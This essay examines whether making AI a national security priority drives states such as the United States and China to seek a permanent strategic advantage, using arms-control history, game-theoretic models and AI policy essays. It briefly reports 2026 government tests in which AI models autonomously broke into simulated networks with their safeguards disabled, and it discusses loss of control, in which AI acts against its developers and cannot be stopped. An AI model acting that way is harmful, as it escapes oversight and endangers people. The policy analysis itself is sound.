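# Whether making AI a national security priority pushes states to seek a permanent advantage over rivals

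## What a security priority is and what a permanent advantage would be

Governments increasingly treat frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, as a matter of national security. Researchers disagree about where this leads. Some expect that a state that sees AI as vital to its survival will try to get so far ahead that no rival could catch up, because a smaller lead might disappear. Others think a government can take AI just as seriously but want much less, and that a bid for dominance would probably fail or start a war. Most of the argument concerns the United States and China, the two countries researchers usually think could build the strongest systems. It also concerns safety, because a state in a hurry may build systems it cannot control.

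### What changes when AI becomes a security priority

A national security priority is a matter that a government treats as bearing on the state's survival or defence. This status affects government spending, among other things. The US military has made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, see these awards as a sign that the government wants AI for military use even while the companies stay independent. Rivals may think the companies and the government are closer than they are. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

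Making AI a security priority brings secrecy as well as funding. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are a prime target for spies because anyone with enough computers can use them to run the model. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on a possible race to build superhuman AI, doubt that even extreme security would keep a determined state out. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Tight security may also put off talented researchers, and gathering the work in a few guarded places makes it easier to destroy in a single attack.

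Defence planners also give a lot of weight to bad cases, even unlikely ones, because they cannot quickly undo their mistakes. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior security officials, gives the example of missile submarines, which deter an attack because the enemy cannot find them. If AI makes research on undersea detection go ten times faster by 2030, the science will have advanced by about a century by 2040, before the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans to build has made its first deployment. Nobody knows whether this will happen. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told the interviewers that leaders hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. But a navy has to choose its ships before this is settled, because it buys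 them to last for decades.

Reasoning of this kind can justify large gambles. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superhuman AI, which could cause human extinction. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build such AI if the United States holds back. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, building looks safer, at 10% against 20%. The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on ranking the two disasters equally. If extinction is instead three times as bad as Chinese dominance, and China has the same 10% chance of losing control of its AI, the expected harm is 0.30 from building and 0.24 from holding back, counting Chinese dominance as 1. Holding back then looks better.

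Making AI a security priority also leads a government to compare itself with rivals, which probably does the most to change what it wants. A country can welcome its neighbour's progress in trade policy, but in defence it cares about the gap between them. Katzke and Futerman call advantage "necessarily relative". Governments have started to measure the gap directly. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, the British and American state bodies that test AI jointly examined how well a Chinese model could hack. It is much harder for a government to say when its lead over a rival is wide enough than to decide that it has spent enough on AI.

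### The hacking results of 2026

Hacking ability was a major reason frontier AI became a security matter in 2026. OpenAI grades its models by how dangerous their abilities are, and on September 1 its *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model at that level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI was grading its own product, but tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, point the same way. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that an Anthropic model was the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which would take a human about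 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. By May a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI then built Zero Energy, a network with much stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had cracked it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

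These tests were easier than real attacks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human team was defending the network, and a configuration error let the models start further inside it than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Coercing a nuclear power would also take far more than breaking into a company. The results are better evidence of how quickly the models are improving. In April the best model sometimes beat a weak network, and eight months later two models beat a strong one every time they finished a run. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) noted that the Canadian government, the European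 Commission and a British ministry had all suffered AI-assisted attacks. These developments give defence ministries reason to ask what the next models will be able to do and who will have them.

### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Arguments about lasting dominance mostly concern AI that can do much more than a good hacker. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a state might gain from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case reaching it first would matter less. They base their analysis on ASI because it offers the clearest case for an overwhelming military advantage.

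The usual account of how one country could get far ahead of its rivals involves an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz describes a scenario in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to replace humans as the main source of progress. Their developers could run many copies at once, each thinking much faster than a person, so the copies would soon produce a more capable successor, which would then do the same. If that happened, an initial lead of a few months could grow to many years. Mateusz is wary of governments counting on this, because nobody knows what conditions would start such a loop or where it would stop.

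Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can correct or stop them. Older weapons do not pose this danger in the same form. A nuclear missile stays in its silo unless people launch it, whereas much of a superintelligence's military value would come from its ability to act on its own. A state could therefore build a superintelligence before any rival and still lose control of it.

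A recent change in American official language has made the word "superintelligence" harder to use. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of a new era. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now. The claim on the government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* that the country is in a race for Super Intelligence therefore covers ordinary AI products too. It does not show on its own that anyone has decided to build a superintelligence in the sense that researchers use.

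### Four goals that people call "winning"

People often talk about winning the AI race without saying what winning would mean. The most modest aim is to keep up, even in second place, by staying strong enough that no rival can dictate terms. Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI improves gradually, the gains will spread across borders, and a country can stay competitive without leading in the technology.

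A more demanding aim is to hold a lead, which means being ahead of a rival in AI capability by some measurable time or margin, whether three months or five years. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman thought the dominant view in American politics was that the country should preserve a general technological advantage over China. They argued that this aim need not include a race to superintelligence.

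The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. On his definition, which Mateusz quotes, an actor has such an advantage when its technology and other strengths are great enough to bring it "complete world domination". This is a very high bar. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to get the political outcome it wanted. Mateusz also cites the people of North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal, who have driven off outsiders with Stone Age weapons. That comparison seems weaker to me, since no modern state has much to gain from subduing the island. But the general point holds. A country could have enough of an edge to win a major war at heavy cost, or to get its way in most negotiations, and still fall well short of Bostrom's definition.

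Katzke and Futerman use a narrower term, decisive military advantage. To provide it, they say, the new AI would have to increase military power very rapidly, because if the gains were slow, other states could build their own systems or attack the project once they saw where it was going. It would also have to undermine existing deterrents, above all a nuclear-armed rival's ability to threaten retaliation. Their term doesn't cover economic or political power, and they say little about how long the advantage would last.

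Patell and Guest, by contrast, make permanence part of the definition. Borrowing from a forthcoming work by Coates, they define a decisive strategic advantage as a state's ability to secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. Yet a page later they consider that rivals might expect an American decisive advantage to be only temporary, though a temporary advantage would not be decisive under their own definition. The slip is small, but it shows how easily the size of an advantage is confused with how long it lasts. The two are separate, since a state could have the power to impose its will for two years and then lose it.

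A permanent advantage is a decisive strategic advantage that rivals have no realistic way to undo. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb in 1945, but it lost that monopoly when the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. With AI, too, rivals might catch up or, as Patell and Guest suggest, find another source of strength outside frontier AI. To rule out both, the leading state would have to stay ahead in everything that matters or stop other countries from developing dangerous technology of their own. Stopping them would require a standing power to inspect and restrain them, which is a much bigger undertaking than building a better model.

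### What the priority would have to cause

A government that treats AI as a security priority will almost certainly want to keep up, and will quite likely want a lead, but it can want either without seeking dominance. To aim for a decisive advantage, it would need some further beliefs, and Mateusz separates several that people tend to argue about as if they were one. The government would have to believe that AI can provide such an advantage, and soon enough to justify the cost. It would also have to consider its own dominance desirable and expect the effort to be worthwhile even after rivals respond, whether by starting a similar project or by attacking the data centres.

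A government with no wish to dominate anyone might still join an AI race out of fear that a rival could win it. Katzke and Futerman assume this defensive motive. The strength of this fear depends partly on whether states can trust each other's promises about future power, and on whether one side's precautions look like threats to the other. Seeking a permanent advantage requires a further motive, because a state might want to be safe from domination for the next ten years without wanting to make its position irreversible.

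The claim that making AI a security priority pushes states to seek a permanent advantage has a stronger and a weaker version. In the stronger version, the priority creates the incentive by itself. Once AI is under the security services, with their budgets and their habit of planning for the worst, states will want a permanent advantage largely regardless of what officials believe about the technology. In the weaker version, the priority creates that incentive only together with other conditions, such as a belief that dominance is attainable and a fear that a rival will reach it first. If the weaker version is right, two governments could spend the same amount on AI and guard it equally closely while only one of them had reason to seek a permanent advantage.

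## How a security priority can turn into a bid for dominance

The stronger version of the claim rests on an argument from international relations theory. States have no higher authority to protect them, so they care how strong they are compared with their rivals. They cannot be sure of each other's intentions, so they prepare for what a rival could do. They also cannot trust each other's promises, so a state that is ahead has a reason to make sure it stays ahead. Each step depends on an assumption, and some of these assumptions fit AI better than others.

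### Why relative position matters

Political scientists call the lack of any authority above states "anarchy." If one country attacks another or breaks a treaty, the victim has no world police to turn to and must rely on its own strength and its allies. Its security then depends on how strong it is compared with the other country.

This step assumes that a rival who gets ahead could do serious harm. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued that the fear of being exploited drives competition between states more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but a fragile one has to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. One of his examples is the American argument over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a safety margin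 to let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Both camps treated the bomb as a matter of national security, but they disagreed about how bad it would be to come second. People in the AI debate disagree about the same thing. Coming second is tolerable if AI strengthens countries gradually, but could be fatal if the winner can disarm everyone else within months.

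Officials can also tilt the comparison by leaving out an option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo that favoured building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would.

### The security dilemma

A state that only wants to be safe can still frighten its neighbours. Jervis defines the security dilemma as the problem that many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain once needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. The Germans knew that Britain could block their trade in a quarrel, whatever the British intended.

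A government might try to reassure its rivals by saying that its AI is for defence. But Jervis points out that even sincere leaders cannot bind their successors, so a cautious planner will ask what a later government could do with the system. This is hard to answer for AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that analysts cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

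Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables, one of which is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. This depends partly on cost and timing. If a dollar of defence more than offsets a dollar of attack, each side can restore its safety by spending less than its rival just spent, and the arms race dies down. If striking first wins, a crisis can turn into war even when neither side wants one.

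The evidence is mixed on whether AI makes attack cheaper relative to defence. The British test described earlier suggests that attacks are becoming very cheap, at least when no human team is defending the network. But defenders can use the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses. Rendall and colleagues report worries that AI will help attackers invent biological weapons or find hidden submarines, but also doubts that even superintelligence could defeat the available countermeasures.

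An intelligence explosion would give an advantage to states that start early, but starting a research programme early is very different from striking first, because the rival keeps its weapons and can respond. The two become similar only if the leader can use its better AI to disarm the rival before it can react.

Beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can do as much damage as the actual balance between them. Jervis describes how European leaders before the First World War generalised from Bismarck's quick victories and assumed that the attacker would win again. They spent heavily on arms, secured allies in advance and felt pressure to move first. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Karl Mueller gives a similar warning about AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage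 and colleagues. A state might attack because it thinks its rival is close to being able to launch a disarming strike with AI, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

Jervis's other variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a state can buy protection without alarming anyone. His example is submarine-launched nuclear missiles. In 1978 these were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and were useless against other submarines, so one side could build more of them without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. A state that wanted only safety could build the missiles and skip research on anti-submarine weapons. But Jervis noted that a state might need that research to find out whether its own submarines were safe.

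AI does much worse on this test. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair a power grid or shut down someone else's. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observe that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so checking how a country uses AI would mean looking into its military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. This could help with systems built into weapons, but it would help less with a general-purpose model, which a government could quietly copy from a company's servers to a military network.

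In the worst of Jervis's possible worlds, offence has the advantage and states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Offensive and defensive AI systems are clearly hard to tell apart, but it is still unclear whether AI favours attack. If it favours defence, two frightened states can both build up their AI and end up fairly safe. The security dilemma explains well why a government would want to keep up or to lead, but it leads to a bid for dominance only when a state believes that nothing less will keep it safe.

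### Promises about future power

A state that expects to lose its lead could try to make a deal with its rival before that happens. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) argued that such deals should nearly always be possible in principle. War harms both sides, so both would do better to agree on its likely result without fighting. He thought that neither anarchy nor the security dilemma alone explains why states fail to do this. States may misjudge each other because they hide how strong or determined they are. They may also face a commitment problem, in which a deal that would suit both sides fails because at least one would later have a reason to break it.

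Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, of which 5 comes this year and 95 afterwards. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning and loses 10 in the fighting, so war is worth 40 to each. Any split that gives both more than 40 is better for them than war. But A is building an AI system that will raise its chance of winning to 90% next year. A could then expect 75.5 from a war over the remaining 95, so it would leave B no more than 19.5. Even if A gave B all of this year's 5, B would get at most 24.5 by waiting, compared with 40 by fighting now. A would gladly promise B 45 to keep the peace this year, but nobody could make A keep that promise once the AI system is running.

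The two states can't reach a deal because power shifts too quickly. If the AI system raised the chance of winning only to 52%, the weaker state could still get as much as 55.6 next year, and the two could find a deal. Powell (2006) showed that a large, rapid shift in power is the basic mechanism behind all three kinds of commitment problem in Fearon's article. The intelligence explosion matters so much here because it could cause such a shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as a bigger danger than hidden information.

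When one state has a temporary lead in AI, the state that is behind fears what the leader will do with its advantage, so it tries to catch up or, in the extreme case, attacks first. The leader fears what the other state will do after catching up. Neither can make a promise that the other has reason to believe, so the leader may conclude that it should use its lead to prevent anyone from ever catching up.

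That conclusion goes further than Fearon's argument. He explains why a state might act before power shifts against it, but that action need not be a bid for permanent advantage. A leading state could instead use its temporary strength to negotiate inspections, or spend the time on defences that would still work after its rival caught up. Seeking a permanent advantage makes sense only if it is better than these alternatives.

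### What permanence is worth

A permanent lead looks much more valuable than a short one. Suppose a lead is worth 1 a year and a government values each year's benefit at 95% of the previous year's. A two-year lead is then worth 1 + 0.95 = 1.95, while a permanent lead is worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, about ten times as much. This is probably the best argument for the stronger version of the claim, because it means a government could want a permanent lead without any ideology or love of power.

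But the lead's value falls from 20 to about 6.9 if rivals have a 10% chance of ending it each year. Even without that risk, a government focused on the next election might value each year's benefit at only 80% of the previous year's. A permanent lead would then be worth 5 and a two-year lead 1.8, so permanence would add much less.

The government also has to consider what happens if it tries and fails. Let p be the chance that the bid succeeds, V the value of success, L the loss from failure, and K the cost of trying, including whatever rivals do in response. The bid is worth making if

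pV > (1 − p)L + K

which is the same as saying that p must be greater than (L + K)/(V + L). With V at 20, the chance of success that a government would need looks like this:

| Loss from failure (L) | Cost of trying (K) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | More than 24% |
| 20 | 1 | More than 52.5% |
| 100 | 1 | More than 84% |
| 5 | 15 | More than 80% |
| 5 | 20 | The bid never pays |

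A large L might represent nuclear war or losing control of the AI. It deters a government from making a bid unless that government is nearly certain of success, so overconfidence is especially dangerous. The state incurs K even if it wins, so if rivals can make K as large as the value of the prize, no amount of confidence makes the bid worthwhile.

The formula assumes that holding back costs nothing, but a frightened government will also count the risk that its rival gains dominance. Suppose a bid has a 30% chance of success, L is 10 and K is 1. The bid is then worth 6 − 7 − 1, or −2, so holding back looks better. Now suppose the government thinks that if it holds back, its rival has a 20% chance of gaining permanent dominance, which would cost it 20. Holding back is now worth −4, so the bid looks better. If the rival's chance is only 5%, holding back is worth −1 and is again the better choice.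 The government takes AI equally seriously in both cases, but its decision changes with its estimate of what the rival will do. A bid for dominance is also likely to make the rival try harder.

### Whether dominance makes a state safer

Realists, who explain world politics mainly through power and the lack of any authority above states, disagree about whether seeking dominance usually makes a state safer. John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that a state can never know how much power will be enough, so the safest position is to be dominant. He thought it practically impossible for a state to dominate the whole world, largely because armies have trouble crossing oceans, unless it had clear nuclear superiority over every other state. Some people think superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, which would put the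 state that had it very close to that exception.

Defensive realists expect bids for dominance to backfire. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states mainly want to keep their position in the system, and that when one grows too strong, the others tend to join forces against it, which political scientists call balancing. Charles Glaser added in *Realists as Optimists* (1994) that even a purely selfish state may do better with arms control than with competition if building more weapons would start a race it might lose or make a nervous rival more dangerous. In the formula, Waltz and Glaser expect K to be large and p to be small.

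History gives some support to each side. Coalitions eventually defeated both Napoleon and Hitler. But balancing can be slow. Jervis notes that three coalitions against Napoleon fell apart before his defeat, partly because members wanted different things and hoped others would do the fighting. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States was dominant for years, and the other major powers did not form a military alliance against it.

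With AI, the answer probably depends on how fast and how visibly a lead grows. Balancing works only if rivals notice the danger and have time to respond, and an intelligence explosion inside a guarded data centre might give them neither warning nor time. If AI improves over years, the defensive realists have the better argument, because other states can build their own systems, steal the leader's or pool their resources.

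### The control proposals of 1946 and the treaties of 1972

Nuclear weapons should be the clearest test of whether making a technology a security priority is enough to cause a bid for permanent dominance. In March 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson released a report by advisers led by David Lilienthal, who proposed that an international authority control uranium and every dangerous stage of nuclear production. In June, Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations. He added punishments that no country could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union, which was already building its own bomb, wanted the American ones destroyed first, and the talks failed.

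The Acheson-Lilienthal proposal shows that officials could treat a weapon as vital to national survival and still recommend giving up their monopoly on it. It is weaker evidence that the United States would have given it up. Under Baruch's terms, the Soviet Union would have had to accept controls while the Americans still had both the bombs and the knowledge to make more, with little more than a promise that they would disarm later. This commitment problem could easily return. Several writers want to concentrate advanced AI research in an international monopoly on the 1946 model, according to Rendall and colleagues, who expect some of the same obstacles.

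The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is a better counterexample. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles to two sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors at either site, and in 1974 they cut this to one site each. Jervis explains that when two countries deter each other by threatening each other's cities, a country that can protect its own cities is free to attack. By limiting its defences, each side gave up a possible route to nuclear superiority.

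Limiting missile defences was easier than limiting AI would be, because the defences were expensive and easy to overwhelm, and satellites could see the large radars they needed. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, which supports Jervis's warning about successors. Even so, the treaty lasted thirty years between two states that each considered the other a mortal threat.

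The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, had a worse record. It banned all biological weapons but included no inspections. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it behind a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. A laboratory that makes biological weapons can look much like one that makes medicines, and AI is closer to this case than to missile defence. A treaty on AI without intrusive inspections could fail in the same way.

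The American experience is more encouraging. The United States kept to its decision for decades while its main rival, the Soviet Union, cheated on an enormous scale without gaining dominance from it. The United States could accept the risk because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. This fits Jervis's view that restraint is easier for a state that can survive being exploited.

These cases count heavily against the stronger version of the claim, at least as a general rule. Other decisions went the opposite way, such as President Truman's order in January 1950 to go ahead with work on the hydrogen bomb. He sided with those who thought it too dangerous to come second. American leaders considered nuclear weapons a matter of survival in both 1950 and 1972. They competed when they feared that a rival could exploit their restraint, and they accepted limits when an advantage looked hard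 to win and cheating would be easy to see.

### Whether a state can promise restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest respond to the commitment problem by asking how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained a decisive advantage. Their reason is American self-interest, since a frightened rival might attack before the United States gains that advantage.

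A penalty that looks large today might look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. A country's intentions can also change, because new leaders may take office or dominance may become more tempting as it gets closer.

A government usually makes a promise believable by attaching a cost to it, and Patell and Guest consider four kinds. A government can tie its hands with a public pledge, which damages its reputation if broken. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. Sunk costs, which a state incurs immediately whatever it does later, don't help much either. An aggressive state would accept them too, since it has even more to gain from not being attacked before it is ready. Installment costs, which a state incurs over time regardless of its behaviour, have the same weakness.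 Patell and Guest put more hope in reducible costs, which a state incurs in advance and recovers only if it keeps its promise.

The paper's mathematical model shows how large the penalty for breaking a pledge of restraint would have to be. A state that might be peaceful or aggressive signals restraint, and its rival decides whether to attack before the state gains its advantage. In the basic model, aggressive states send the same signal as peaceful ones to avoid being attacked, so the rival can't tell them apart. A pledge can still work if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the value of dominance, because then even an aggressive state prefers to keep its word. If dominance is worth 20, as in the earlier example, a penalty of 5 would not deter a determined aggressor.

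Patell and Guest also propose measures that the United States could start on soon. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint and adopt public rules for its own use of AI, including audits whenever someone removes a safeguard. It could also stop hiding AI weapons in secret programmes that only a handful of people in Congress know about. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, though it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill, for example, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, but an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Patell and Guest admit that some of these measures could backfire,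 because new rules for AI weapons might convince rivals that such weapons are on the way.

A more ambitious approach would make it impossible for the United States to misuse its advantage, for instance by building AI that refuses to help with such an attack. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would also need to know that no secret model lacked the restriction, and that the approved models would not help build an unrestricted successor. A restriction that survived every new generation of AI might itself be dangerous, since people may need to correct an AI system's goals.

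Patell and Guest label three further mechanisms as speculative:

- **Escrow** would put valuable assets in a third party's hands. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if it broke its promise.
- **Active shields** are weapons with built-in limits that let them fire only in response to an attack.
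- **Automatic degradation** would lock or destroy important American assets, such as the power supply of military data centres, after an American first strike.

The United States is very unlikely to agree to any of this today, according to the paper. The weapons would need some way to recognise who had attacked first, and each side would have a reason to fool them. An American government strong enough to dominate its rivals might also be able to take its assets back by force.

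Restraint is more realistic when rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain one, and whether it would use such an advantage against them. Several modest measures together might then reassure a rival enough to prevent an attack. This argument seems the most useful part of the paper, because governments are likely to remain uncertain about all three questions for some time.

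The proposal does much less to address the leader's own fears. It deals with what the United States might do to China, for example, but not with what China might do after catching up. Patell and Guest leave mutual restraint to future research. Until someone works out how both countries could bind themselves to it, an American government that expects to lose its lead would still have a reason to try to make that lead permanent.

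## The case for seeking a lasting lead

Patell and Guest worry about how rivals will react to an American advantage, but many people who argue for a lead in AI worry more about what happens if the United States loses it. They give several reasons and often mix them together. One is that superintelligence will let its owner dominate everyone else, so the United States should get it first. Another is that democracies could use an advantage in AI to build a coalition that most of the world would want to join. A more modest reason is that a country well ahead of its rivals can slow down to make its AI safe without being overtaken. These arguments depend on different assumptions and require leads of very different lengths.

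### Dominance as the goal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for dominance in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He accepts that a country can fall behind in one military technology, such as stealth aircraft, and make up for it with others. He thinks superintelligence is different because it would speed up research in every field at once. Billions of automated scientists could produce a century of military progress in less than ten years, and robot factories could then build the new weapons in huge numbers.

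Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a large technological lead would decide a war is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences, but an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a rival with nuclear weapons. If the intelligence explosion is fast, he thinks a few months might be enough.

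The comparison depends on how much AI speeds up military research. If a century of progress takes ten years, a lead of two or three years is as big as the gap in 1991. If AI only doubles the pace, a three-year lead amounts to six years of progress at the old pace, which is much less frightening. Technology also only partly explains Iraq's defeat. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the coalition's weapons did so much damage partly because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly.

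Aschenbrenner's other main claim is that an authoritarian winner could make its rule permanent. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police, who might mutiny or refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with superintelligence could replace them with machines that always obey and use AI to check every citizen for disloyalty. Aschenbrenner trusts democracy because it lets people find and correct their mistakes, and he doesn't claim to know which values are right. He fears a dictator with this much power could stop people from ever correcting their mistakes again. He admits he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would do with superintelligence, but its record makes him unwilling to take the chance.

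Aschenbrenner also thought in 2024 that Americans were too relaxed about China. By his estimate, China could already make AI chips that were only two or three times worse for their price than Nvidia's. In the previous decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal the key research or even a finished model, because security at American companies was weak. He wanted the companies to fix this at once, build their largest data centres in the United States and work with the military and the intelligence agencies.

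If a dictatorship could make itself permanent whenever it got superintelligence, a two-year American lead would delay the danger by only two years. The United States would have to use that time to stop any authoritarian rival from ever reaching the same position. Aschenbrenner proposes doing this by offering China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading the most dangerous technology.

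The deal faces the commitment problem, since China could not hold the United States to its promise and might attack the American data centres before receiving the offer. Aschenbrenner recognises this danger and hopes the deal would prevent a last attempt at sabotage, but he doesn't explain why China would trust it.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, also treats dominance as the goal. *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026) argues that the United States cannot rely on defenders to keep up with attackers. Making a deadly virus in a laboratory will probably cost far less than protecting people from it. Mahmood also says that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, catch up with the best systems in three months on average. Terrorists and hostile states could therefore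 get a dangerous new ability soon after an American company develops it.

Mahmood wants the United States to maintain and widen its lead but doesn't say that the lead should be permanent. Two of his proposals still point toward permanence. He wants the government to be able to track, and potentially disable, foreign projects that develop dangerous capabilities. He also wants foreign adversaries to prove, by technical means, that they are not using AI to threaten American lives. A government that could impose both measures on every rival would have much of the power to inspect and restrain that a permanent advantage requires. Officials could build that power one security measure at a time without ever deciding to seek a permanent lead.

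### A coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposes that democracies jointly hold the lead in AI. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, since it could make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He concludes that democracies need to be ahead when powerful AI arrives so that they can set the terms.

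Amodei calls his plan the "entente strategy", a term from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly and try to keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from their adversaries. They would use the resulting AI to gain military superiority, and share its benefits with countries that supported the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become more isolated, until even they would do better to stop competing and accept the same offer.

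The supply chain is the most practical part of the plan, because the most advanced chips depend on companies in the United States and a few friendly places, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on behalf of Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor in whether China catches up. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) cited a projection that the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and would gain commercially from tighter controls, so its forecasts deserve some caution.

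Amodei asks for a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one". He hopes the coalition could then make it durable and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the democracies dominant. The plan could therefore start with a short lead, but its best outcome is a permanent advantage for democracies, even if most countries join the coalition willingly.

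He also hopes that AI will weaken authoritarian governments from within. The coalition could offer people uncensored information and AI services that their rulers could not technically block, including expert advice for dissidents. The Chinese government would probably see this as an attempt to overthrow it, which would give it much less reason to take the bargain. If China believed Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference, it would find that offer easier to accept.

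Amodei was more careful about sovereignty in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026. Each country in the coalition would keep full authority over its own affairs, and less democratic countries could join if they met the coalition's standards. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so China would still need to change how it governs to join.

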